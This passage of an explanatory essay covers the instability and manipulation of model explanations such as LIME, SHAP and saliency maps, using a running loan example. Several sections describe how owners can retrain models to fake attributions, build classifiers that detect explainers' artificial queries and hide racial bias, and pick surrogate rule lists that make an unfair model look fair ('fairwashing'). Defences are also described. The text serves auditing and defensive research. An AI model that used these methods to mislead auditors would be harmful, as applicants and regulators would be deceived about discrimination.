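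A language model's weights file is a completely faithful explanation of the model, but a useless one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading nonstop at 238 words per minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits.

They propose giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of the system's behaviour that matter for the application. If a simple surrogate performs well enough, a firm could instead deploy the surrogate and explain it exactly. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not limit explanations that are right 95% of the time. A partial explanation can also be free of errors. The three-part rule for Mr Smith is true of everyone who meets its conditions, though it does not cover anyone else.

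### Two income measures and one reason

A short list can reduce stability as well as accuracy. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable.

In the theorem, an algorithm is uniformly stable if retraining it with one example added or removed can change its error on any case, however unusual, by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. An algorithm is sparse if it gives weight to at most one of two features that are identical throughout the training data. Having few non-zero weights is not enough to meet this definition.

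The lasso and ridge regression are on opposite sides of this divide. Both fit a linear formula by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the weights, which is based on the sum of their absolute values for the lasso and the sum of their squares for ridge. If two features carry the same information, the lasso's penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, so tiny differences in the data determine how the weight is divided. Ridge's penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so ridge splits the weight between the two features.

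Suppose Mr Smith's bank records income twice, from a payslip and from a tax return. Four past applicants have payslips of −2, −1, 1 and 2, measured in tens of thousands of euros above or below the average. The bank gives one point per ten thousand euros, so their incomes are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2 points. Their tax returns show the same figures, except that the last one reads 1.9. Then a clerk corrects that entry to 2.1, a change of 2,000 euros. The table shows the weights before and after. (The lasso here minimises half the squared error plus 0.3 times its penalty, and ridge half the squared error plus 0.15 times its penalty.)

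| Last tax return | Lasso, payslip | Lasso, tax return | Ridge, payslip | Ridge, tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

One correction in one file moves the lasso's entire weight from the payslip to the tax return. This changes the reason the lasso gives, but its predictions barely change. Mr Smith's income is 12,000 euros below average on both documents, and the estimated effect of that shortfall goes from −1.16 points to −1.14.

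To show that a flipped reason can produce a large error, the proof uses a person whose two records disagree. Suppose the payslip and the tax return match in all n past files, and the lasso has put all the weight on the payslip. A new applicant is then added whose payslip entry is zero by mistake and whose tax return is correct. Both records fit the old files equally well, but only the tax return fits the new one, so the lasso moves all the weight to the tax return. Its error on the new applicant drops from the full value of the income to a small remainder. This drop is equally large however many old files there are, so the lasso is not uniformly stable. (If the lasso had started with the tax return, a zero in that entry would have the same effect.) Ridge starts from equal weights, and one new file moves them less as n grows, provided the penalty grows in proportion to n.

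### What the theorem means for LIME and for top-three lists

In the theorem's terms, LIME's training data are its altered copies of the input. If the step that selects K features is sparse in the strict sense, the theorem applies to it, and for some sets of copies one extra copy could change the explanation substantially. But this worst case depends on duplicate features, and LIME switches pieces of the input off at random, so two words in a text will rarely be switched off in exactly the same copies, even if they are synonyms. Sampling error is a more likely source of instability. The theorem also does not cover changes to Mr Smith's file or retraining of the bank's model, because it considers only changes to the data used for the fit.

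SHAP usually scores every feature, and the software or the bank then prints the top three. The theorem does not cover that step, since nothing sparse has been fitted, but the printed reasons still cannot change gradually. If one applicant's main reason is income and another's is missed payments, the main reason has to switch abruptly somewhere between their two files, even if every score varies smoothly. The switch may affect few people. A short list stays the same over a wide range of files when the last feature on it scores well above the first one left off.

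Short explanations can be stable, because the theorem concerns algorithms that choose which features to keep. If a bank chose its two reporting categories before looking at the data, those categories would never change.

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same file and the same model can give different coefficients. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Suppose that with unlimited copies LIME would give a weight of 0.30 to income and 0.28 to time in the job, and that each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a run puts the two features in the wrong order 39% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes 25 times as many copies, and the order is still wrong 8% of the time. A letter that named both features without ranking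 them would avoid this mistake, but it would have to include one more reason.

SHAP also relies on sampling. It draws combinations of features to treat as known and fills in the others from a "background" sample of other people's files. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the explanation changes with these draws. They used four datasets with 8 to 16 features: German Credit, Diabetes, census records from Virginia, and Give Me Some Credit, a large set of borrowers. On each dataset they trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. Holding each model fixed, they explained every test case five times, with 100 background files per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

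The table gives results for the FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background files.

| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature differs somewhere in five runs | Top three differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On the census data, the top three reasons differed in 24% of comparisons. These figures are for the neural network that varied most. The main reason was fairly stable on the two small datasets, but on Give Me Some Credit, two thirds of borrowers would have received a different main reason in at least one of five runs with the same model and the same file.

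Explanations could change between runs even when the model was confident in its prediction. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant, whom Hwang and colleagues call Alice, a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run attributed this to the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another shared none of these features and listed the state of her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

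Despite all this, the scores looked stable. Hwang and colleagues also computed the ordinary distance between each pair of score lists, ‖φ − φ′‖, and compared it with a threshold derived from random lists. In their main tests, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0%. An invented example shows how the top features can change while the distance stays small. One run gives six features the scores 0.052, 0.050, 0.048, 0.046, 0.044 and 0.042, and another gives them the same scores in reverse order. All of the top three features change, but the distance is only 0.017. If a dominant feature instead fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and no other score changed, the distance would be three times as large and the ranking would stay the same.

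The contrast between 0% and 49% somewhat exaggerates the point because the two thresholds are not equally strict. Replacing one feature in the top three was enough to exceed the threshold for lists. The threshold for scores assumes that a total of 0.4 is spread at random over the features, which for ten features is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, a run was typically only 0.006 to 0.010 from an explanation that used all the training files as background, so almost nothing could have exceeded the score threshold. However, the changes in the top features do not depend on either threshold, and they are what an applicant would see.

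Shorter lists were more stable than longer ones in some cases and less stable in others. On German Credit, the set of the top two features changed in 14% of comparisons, the top three in 26%, the top four in 36% and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. On Give Me Some Credit, the top two changed slightly more often than the top three under random sampling. This fits the argument about gaps, because when the second and third features are nearly tied, a list of two changes easily but a list of three may stay the same.

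Explanations looked less stable when sparsity was severe. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features and allowed each explanation only ten non-zero scores. Two runs on the same patient shared about five of the ten features on average, and the top three differed in about 80% of comparisons. The dataset was small and differed from the others in several ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of the ten-score limit.

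Retraining the model with a new random seed was a separate source of change. It usually altered explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. That kind of change may be entirely faithful, since the retrained model may really decide differently. (A bank that can choose among equally accurate models, or equally accurate rule lists, can also choose its reasons.)

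### Drawing more samples

Using more background files reduces sampling noise. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the whole training set as background reduced the share to nearly zero. On German Credit, it was still 9% to 13% for the neural networks even with the full background, because 16 features have 65,536 combinations and SHAP tried only 1,024 of them.

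Using more background files doesn't make the explanation longer, but it takes the bank more computing time. In one of the study's setups, 9,000 explanations with 100 background files took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background files, 1,600 files would take about two and a half minutes per applicant, which seems acceptable for a loan decision but perhaps not for a website that explains every recommendation.

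Choosing the background more carefully gave mixed results. A compression method called CTE, designed to represent the training data with few files, reduced the disagreement over the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 43% to 32%. With the K-Means method, which replaces the background with 100 typical profiles, repeated runs agreed closely. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of K-Means explanations had a different top three from the version with the full background, against 6% for random sampling. These explanations are not exactly errors, because K-Means compares the applicant with a different population, but they are poor ones if the letter implies a comparison with the bank's actual customers. A test that only checked whether repeated runs agreed would have rated K-Means best.

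### Grouping features that can replace each other

Adding the weights of the payslip and the tax return helps, but collecting more samples would not, because the conflict there is in the data. In the worked example, the sums before and after the correction are 0.97 and 0.95 for the lasso and 0.99 and 0.98 for ridge. "Income" is therefore a steady reason under either method, and it is shorter than naming both documents.

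If X₁ and X₂ are near-duplicates, and so are X₃ and X₄, a model needs only one feature from each pair. For feature selection in such cases, *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting all four stable models, (X₁, X₃), (X₁, X₄), (X₂, X₃) and (X₂, X₄), and identifying which features are substitutes. A full list of models soon becomes unreadable, since ten such pairs would give 1,024 models, but the list of substitutes would have only ten lines.

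Grouping works best when the features measure the same thing. "Income" is a natural label for a payslip and a tax return, but the only accurate label for a group containing income, savings and postcode is something as vague as "circumstances". A label can also hide details an applicant needs. If the tax return contains a typing error, Mr Smith cannot tell from "income" which document to correct.

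### Reporting the uncertainty

Hwang and colleagues recommend that practitioners report several SHAP runs instead of treating one as the explanation. Their sample report for Alice lists six features with the median score, the range of scores, the range of ranks and the number of runs in which each feature made the top three. The amount of credit had a median score of 0.042, with scores from 0.018 to 0.088 and ranks from first to sixth. As an illustration, they count a feature as part of a stable core if it appears in the top three in at least four of the five runs. By this measure, Alice has no core features, while the median German Credit applicant has three.

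This remedy is the most candid and the hardest to read. It replaces three named reasons with a six-row table, and someone has to explain what a range of ranks is. A bank could print only the stable core, which would give most German Credit applicants a short, dependable list but leave Alice with no reasons for a refusal that the model predicts with near certainty. The bank would have to tell her that several factors contributed about equally, which may well be true. Hwang and colleagues do not settle how to convey such variation to people without training, and their study involved no readers.

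### Training the model to have clear winners

The last remedy changes the model so that its top features are harder to displace. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, start from the gap between two features' scores in a gradient map, h = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x), where feature i is in the top k and feature j is not. They average this gap along straight lines from x to nearby inputs and call the result the thickness of the ranking. It is large if feature i stays well ahead of feature j throughout the neighbourhood. Calculating it during training would take too long, so they use a lower bound,

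thickness ≥ h − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where ε is the size of the neighbourhood and Hᵢ is the rate at which the score of feature i changes as the input changes. A wide gap raises the bound, and strong curvature lowers it.

Their training method, R2ET, therefore minimises

classification error − λ₁ × (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ × (size of the curvature).

When λ₁ is zero, this is the curvature smoothing that others had used to stabilize whole saliency maps. Chen and colleagues tested each version by altering inputs slightly to push features out of the top k while keeping the predicted class the same. The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top k, with k = 8 for the first three datasets, which are tabular, and k = 50 for the rest, which are images and graphs.

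| Dataset | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty only | Gap term only | R2ET, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

On the tabular datasets, the improvement came from the gap term, and the curvature penalty alone did slightly worse than ordinary training. Curvature mattered more on the two image datasets. The full method was not always the best, and on Bank it did worse than no defence. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on a bound instead of the thickness itself. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, with no gap term, preserved 99.5% of the top features on COMPAS, more than any version of R2ET.

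The choice of distance mattered in this experiment too. On the ADHD graphs, an attack that tried to move the whole map as far as possible left 81% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while an attack on the ranking left 46%. Anyone who had tried only the first attack would have thought the top features fairly secure.

R2ET does not lengthen the list or give the reader more to interpret. Wider gaps should also protect a list against sampling noise, since only larger noise could reverse the order, but Chen and colleagues tested gradient-based explanations under attack, not repeated runs of LIME or SHAP. The drawback is that R2ET changes the model. For an applicant like Alice, whose leading factors are nearly tied, it can produce a clear top three only by changing how much the model's output responds to each factor.

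## Why attributions can change while predictions stay the same

R2ET retrains a model to make its explanations harder to change. An owner can also retrain a model to make its explanations misleading, without changing the decisions that anyone checks. Ordinary testing compares a model's outputs with known answers on realistic data, so it doesn't check the other things that attributions depend on. Gradient attributions depend on the model's slope at each input, and LIME and SHAP depend on its outputs for records that no real person would have.

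### A slope that no applicant reveals

If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, every real applicant lies on one straight line on a graph with yearly income on the horizontal axis and tax on the vertical axis, both in thousands of euros. Mr Smith is at (30, 12) and the average applicant is at (42, 16.8). The bank's score can be pictured as the height of a stiff, flat sheet of card above the graph. The applicants fix the card's height along the line, but the card can still tilt around that line because there are no applicants on either side.

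The three formulas below correspond to three positions of the card and leave out Mr Smith's job and missed payment. The Shapley values come from the usual version of SHAP, which creates points off the line by pairing one person's income with another's tax.

| Formula for the score | Mr Smith's score | Gradient (income, tax) | Shapley values (income, tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × income | 3.0 | 0.1, 0 | −1.2, 0 |
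| 0.25 × tax | 3.0 | 0, 0.25 | 0, −1.2 |
| 2 × tax − 0.7 × income | 3.0 | −0.7, 2 | +8.4, −9.6 |

Each applicant gets the same score from all three formulas, so no test on real applicants can distinguish the formulas. But in the first attribution Mr Smith's income lowers his score, in the second his tax lowers it, and in the third his low income raises it strongly. The third attribution comes mostly from the slope across the line, which has no effect on anyone's score.

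Each gradient is correct for its own formula, and all three have a faithfulness error of zero by the measure that Tadesse and colleagues use. But the third is a poor guide to what happens to real people, whose income cannot change without their tax changing too. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what a model computes and still mislead readers about how the model behaves.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed tax rate in this way to show how a bank could hide discrimination. The bank gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax), which is zero for every taxpayer. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender affects the predictions exactly as much as before but accounts for less than 0.1% of the total absolute weight. A reader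 who added the contributions of income and tax would see them almost cancel, so grouping features that can replace each other would expose this particular fraud.

The general theorem covers curved surfaces as well as straight lines. Suppose realistic data vary in d independent ways, while the model has D features. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier, there is another that gives identical outputs on all realistic data and has a gradient map within a mean squared error of d/D of any chosen map. The data fix the slope in d directions. After rescaling, each of these adds a squared error of at most 1, and the slopes in the other D − d directions can match the chosen map exactly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so if realistic photographs varied in 30 ways, the error would be at most 0.01. For income and tax the limit is 0.5, which guarantees very little. The theorem is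 therefore most worrying for images and for files with many overlapping features. It proves that the second classifier exists but doesn't show that anyone can train it.

### Altered images

In the income example, the slope is the same everywhere. In a neural network it varies, so a small change to the input can produce a very different attribution map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested this on 512 ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly. They altered each picture too slightly for a person to notice, and kept only alterations that left the predicted class unchanged.

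Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness levels replaced, on average, over 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for all three attribution methods in the study. The broad shape of the maps hardly changed, so this figure overstates the visible change. Deliberate alterations had a larger effect, in one picture moving the focus of the map from a lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Explanations based on influential training examples were also vulnerable. On average, only two of the top five examples stayed in the top five after a deliberate alteration.

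*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* went further by making the map match a target. The map for a photograph of a dog became that of a cat, and the map for another picture spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The experiment tested six attribution methods on 100 pictures each. The network's classifications all stayed the same, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

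Ghorbani and colleagues attribute these results to the network, not to a flaw in the attribution methods. A gradient map gives the correct slope at both the original and the altered picture, but the network's slope changes sharply between them. They explain this by the large number of pixels and the network's curvature. Their simplest example, a one-layer network, illustrates only part of this explanation. Its gradient always points along the same weights, so an alteration can make all the scores larger or smaller but cannot change their order. The map can move from the lorry to the cloud only in a network with more layers. In such networks, the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the prediction fastest, so an alteration can change one without changing the other.

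### Altered models

A model's owner can change the explanation of every picture by altering the model once, while an outsider has to alter each picture separately. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three standard ImageNet networks so that their saliency maps would highlight the edge of the frame whatever the picture showed. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points. When they targeted Grad-CAM, between 82% and 97% of 10,000 test pictures met their criterion for success, depending on the network.

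Heo and colleagues found a more specific deception harder: swapping the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. The swap usually worked on one network, gave mixed results on the second and almost never worked on the third.

They also checked whether retraining had changed what the network relied on, which could have made the new maps accurate. When they removed pixels in the order ranked by the original map, the manipulated network's performance fell about as fast as the original network's. Removing the pixels highlighted by the new map reduced its performance less than removing pixels at random. The manipulated network therefore still relied on the same evidence as before, which the new map misrepresented.

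Anders and colleagues altered networks so that their gradient maps resembled the number 42 for pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, while the outputs for each picture stayed nearly the same and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. This is a stronger result than Heo's, whose networks kept roughly the same accuracy, because many individual predictions can change even when accuracy barely does.

### Models that recognise the explainer's files

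The bank that hid a postcode rule behind a switch was invented, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* and measured how well they worked. These classifiers classified real cases by race or gender alone and artificial-looking ones by a harmless "decoy" feature. The data were records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), statistics on American communities, and German credit files. The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded on cases held back from training. Success means that the decoy ranked first for LIME, and that race or gender lost first place for SHAP.

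| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Decisions kept when misleading SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The last column compares the deceptive classifiers' decisions with those of the openly biased ones. The classifiers that misled LIME made the same decisions in every case. Those that misled SHAP sometimes mistook a real file for an artificial one, so they made different decisions in 9% to 25% of cases and would have discriminated less consistently.

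SHAP resisted attacks with two decoys better than attacks with one. Slack and colleagues think this is because SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which spreads credit over several features when no single one explains the output. Whether LIME is the weaker method also depends on how well the classifier recognises artificial files. On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, race began to slip gradually from first place in SHAP's explanations at about 0.45. LIME resisted the attack up to a higher score, but failed almost completely above 0.8.

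Six years later, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then tried to combine the two methods' strengths by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination resisted the attack until recognition reached about 0.75, after which its resistance declined gradually. However, Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the classifiers were designed to mislead LIME or SHAP, not the combination. The combination also loses one of SHAP's main attractions, since its scores no longer add up to the model's output.

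The same design has become a standard test for new methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses it on the same three datasets and divides the importance in each explanation among the sensitive feature, the decoys and everything else. Other recent work has made manipulation easier or extended it to newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) presents a way to change explanations of images without access to the model's internals. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates the explanation maps of models based on CLIP, which matches images with text, without changing their predictions. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), counts this weakness among the most significant findings in research on whether explanations are fair.

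### Is legibility to blame?

None of these manipulations depended on the explanation being easy to read. Researchers manipulated plain gradient maps, which are among the noisiest, as well as cleaner ones. All of these methods use gradients or outputs that nobody has checked.

A map that changes little under random noise can still be manipulated, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, gives cleaner maps than the plain gradient. When Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the correlation between the maps before and after was 0.91 for LRP and 0.32 for the gradient. Yet LRP was one of the six methods that reproduced a chosen map in the earlier experiment.

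SmoothGrad's clean maps were harder to rig. When Heo and colleagues tried to make them highlight the edge of the frame, the maps looked convincingly false only after the network had lost about ten percentage points of top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures with the right answer among its first five guesses), compared with about one point for their other manipulations. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of a picture, so the network's owner has to control the slope at all of them. This result comes from a single network, and the researchers judged the maps by eye, but it is some evidence against the idea that tidy explanations are easier to rig.

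Showing only a short list of scores seems to help a manipulator mainly when the manipulation is incomplete. For one COMPAS defendant, the manipulation reduced LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and gave the decoy a score of 0.42, so a complete list would have hidden race just as well as a list of one. In a similar example, SHAP still gave race part of its original score, so a longer list would have given an auditor a clue.

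No study appears to have applied the same manipulation to a simple and a complex attribution of the same model and compared the success rates. The closest comparison is between LIME and SHAP, but they also differ in how they generate samples, weight them and divide credit among features, so the difference in their failure rates is weak evidence about the effect of simplicity.

Legibility probably does its harm by making false explanations more persuasive. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) cites research in which people trusted explanations whether or not they were correct, especially if the explanations looked appealing or confirmed a bias. A false attribution map should therefore convince more people if it is clean than if it is speckled. This remains an inference, because the manipulation experiments tested networks and classifiers, not readers.

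### Projecting the explanation onto realistic data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of a gradient that points away from the data manifold. For income and tax, this means keeping only the slope along the line. All three formulas then get the same explanation, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. In the discrimination example, gender keeps its weight of 0.9 and the enormous weights on income and tax disappear.

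The projected maps of the original and manipulated image networks also looked alike. When Anders and colleagues trained a network specifically to defeat the projection, its projected maps changed much less than unprojected maps had. An owner who keeps a network's decisions on realistic data unchanged can do little to alter its projected maps, because those decisions determine the slope along the manifold. The method does not guarantee the same protection against an outsider who alters a picture, since the slope along the manifold can also vary between pictures.

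Projection makes maps easier to read because it removes the slopes pointing off the manifold, which training leaves largely to chance, and so removes noise. Whether the projected explanation is faithful depends on the question. It describes how the score changes among real applicants, but it does not show whether the bank's model used Mr Smith's income or his tax. If tax were replaced by a feature that closely tracks sex or race, projection could attribute part of the score to that feature even in a model that never uses it.

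Someone also has to estimate the manifold. For small pictures of digits and clothes, fitting a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours was enough. CIFAR-10 required a separate neural network and about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues describe larger datasets such as ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding. An auditor would have to make its own estimate, because a bank that supplied one could choose an estimate that favoured the bank.

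### Asking only about realistic files

The corresponding defence for LIME and SHAP is to query the model with realistic records. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) does this by replacing the usual artificial records with the output of data generators that imitate the original dataset. The title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A classifier that cannot distinguish the generated records from real ones has to treat both the same way.

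For Mr Smith, a realistic version of SHAP would never pair his income with someone else's tax. Once his income is known, so is his tax, and whichever of the two comes first gets the full −1.2. Averaged over both orders, each gets −0.6 under all three formulas. This removes the manipulation but makes the explanation less sparse, because a bank that looks only at income now has two reasons to report instead of one. Sarpong and Commey point out that the usual and the realistic Shapley values agree only when the features are independent.

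*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that still changes features independently but disregards the model's output wherever the resulting file is unrealistic. This requires a second model to classify files as realistic or unrealistic, and its errors can allow manipulation or exclude unusual but genuine applicants from the calculation.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that Shapley values remain open to manipulation in regions with little data, even when they fill in missing features according to the known ones. The paper retrained a biased income classifier to reverse the effect of sex for inputs away from the data, while over 99% of its test predictions stayed the same. The paper's own version, JBshap, gives little weight to improbable inputs and resisted the change.

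Realistic sampling is meant to counter an owner who hides a switch in the model. It works only if the auditor controls the generator, because a dishonest provider could go back to the old files or choose a generator that produces the answer it prefers.

Unrealistic inputs can also make explanations misleading when nobody is manipulating them. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour may change the model's prediction because it has never seen such a picture, even though the sky is irrelevant. The researchers retrain the model so that erasing irrelevant parts of a picture no longer changes its prediction, while keeping its predictions close to the original model's. The explanations become sparser and more faithful to the retrained model. This helps an engineer who wants better explanations, but it doesn't stop a model's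 owner from deliberately making them worse.

### Constraining curvature

Lower curvature limits how much a small change to the input can alter a gradient map, so it protects mainly against outsiders who tamper with the input. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a network with small weights, rounded activations and a penalty on curvature. Under the same random noise as before, the correlation between the original and new gradient maps rose from 0.32 to 0.73, and for LRP it rose from 0.91 to 0.98. Moderate settings kept accuracy comparable, but pushing any of the three measures too far reduced it. The test used random noise, so it does not show how well the network would resist someone who searched for the worst alteration.

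This approach smooths the network itself, so the smoother maps remain faithful to it. But it does little to restrain an owner, who controls the training and can comply with a limit on curvature while still choosing a misleading slope. All three formulas for income and tax have zero curvature, so their gradients are perfectly stable. A regulator who tested only for stability would approve even the one that counts a low income in the applicant's favour.

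## How simple summaries can make an unfair model look fair

A model's owner can hide discrimination without changing the model. If a bank has to explain its lending as a whole, it can publish a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a short rule list, that imitates the original. Many different lists may imitate the model about equally well, and some of them treat women or minorities better than the model does, so the bank can publish one of those. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

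The usual measure of fairness compares approval rates between groups. If a bank lends to 47% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, its demographic parity gap is 17 percentage points. A gap does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways that matter for repayment. Other measures of fairness account for who repaid. But anyone who knows the decisions and the applicants' sex can calculate the demographic parity gap.

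### Picking one list out of fifty

Aïvodji's group wrote a program called LaundryML. It starts from a group of people who have demanded an explanation, together with the model's decisions about them, and searches for the rule list that minimises

(1 − β) × (share of decisions the list gets wrong) + β × (the list's gap) + λ × (number of rules).

A larger β favours fairer-looking lists, and a larger λ favours shorter ones. The program then bars one condition in the winning list and searches again to find a different list. The researchers collected 50 lists for each setting of β and λ, discarded any whose gap was more than half the model's, and chose the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

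One model used US census records to predict who earns over 50,000 dollars, and its predictions had a gap of 13 points between men and women. The list chosen to summarize the model had a gap of only 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 91% of people. An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second for the model and last for the list. On Florida criminal records, the model had a racial gap of 17 points and the chosen list had a gap of 8, but the list agreed with the model on only 75% of people, low enough to make an auditor suspicious.

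Single decisions were easier to whitewash, because the list only had to match the model's decision about one person and look fair among people with similar files. The census model had rejected 2,634 women for whom the gap among similar people was above five points. When fairness was weighted heavily, LaundryML found a list for each of them that gave the same answer as the model and had no gap.

### How much cheating high fidelity allows

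Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for loans, and the bank's model accepts 188 of the men (47%) and 60 of the women (30%). A published list that summarizes the model would halve this gap if it accepted 17 more women, raising their rate to 38.5%. If the list matches the model on every other decision, it differs on only 17 of the 600 applicants (2.8%), so its fidelity is 97% even though it shows only half of the bank's gap.

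In general, reducing the gap by r requires changing the outcomes of at least r × q of all applicants, where q is the smaller group's share of applicants. The table shows the highest fidelity a list can have after shrinking a gap of 17 points, if the disadvantaged group is the smaller one.

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Gap halved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 95.8% | 91.5% |
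| One third | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| One tenth | 99.2% | 98.3% |

High fidelity therefore protects small minorities least. These figures are upper limits, because a short list makes other mistakes too, but the bank can choose a list whose mistakes help hide the gap. An honest list might be wrong about 36 of the 600 applicants, with no pattern to the errors. Suppose another list is also wrong about 36, but 34 of them are women whom the model refused and the list accepts. This list has the same fidelity as the honest one and shows no gap.

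Even an honest list tends to understate the gap, as Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, prove. Suppose the list accepts a share T of the people the model accepts and a share F of those it refuses, and that both shares are the same for men and women. If the model accepts a share p of a group, the list accepts

T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (T − F) × p.

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's leaves a gap of (T − F) times the model's own. With T at 95% and F at 5%, 17 points become 15.3. An auditor therefore cannot treat every understated gap as fraud. (If T and F happen to differ between the groups, an honest list can also overstate the gap.)

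### Measuring the risk on four datasets

Whether a suitable short list exists depends on the model and the data, and an optimisation can find out:

maximise fidelity(e), subject to gap(e) ≤ ε,

where e is the surrogate and ε is the largest gap the bank is willing to show. Solving this for many values of ε gives the best fidelity available at each apparent gap. If fidelity barely falls as ε shrinks, fairwashing costs the bank almost nothing.

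Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues did this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) for 300 values of ε, four measures of fairness and several types of model, including neural networks. The last column of the table gives the fidelity of explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model. These explanations were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums much like the bank's points formula.

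| Dataset | Prediction | Groups compared | Models' gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Earning over 50,000 dollars | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Opening a deposit account | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | Missing credit card payments | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

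The Default Credit result is weak evidence because there was hardly any gap to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap and the lowest fidelity, but a formula fitted without a limit on unfairness also imitated the COMPAS models poorly. Across the datasets, adding the limit lowered fidelity only slightly, so low fidelity would not have revealed the manipulation.

The manipulated explanations did about as well on people held back from the fitting, and Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that most would pass an audit that tested them on new people. Many also still worked when the model changed. One formula for the Adult Income dataset matched a neural network's predictions for 95% of people and those of three other types of model for 93% to 95%, presumably because the models mostly agreed with one another. A bank could therefore update its model and keep its old explanation, although some formulas did not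 transfer to other models within the required limit on unfairness.

The optimisation can also hold fidelity fixed and search for the smallest gap. Researchers call a collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. At the same fidelity, the gap varied more widely on Adult Income than on COMPAS, so an owner would have had more room to cheat on Adult Income. This range measures only the opportunity for fairwashing, so an honest owner would get the same result as a dishonest one with the same model.

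### What law students trusted

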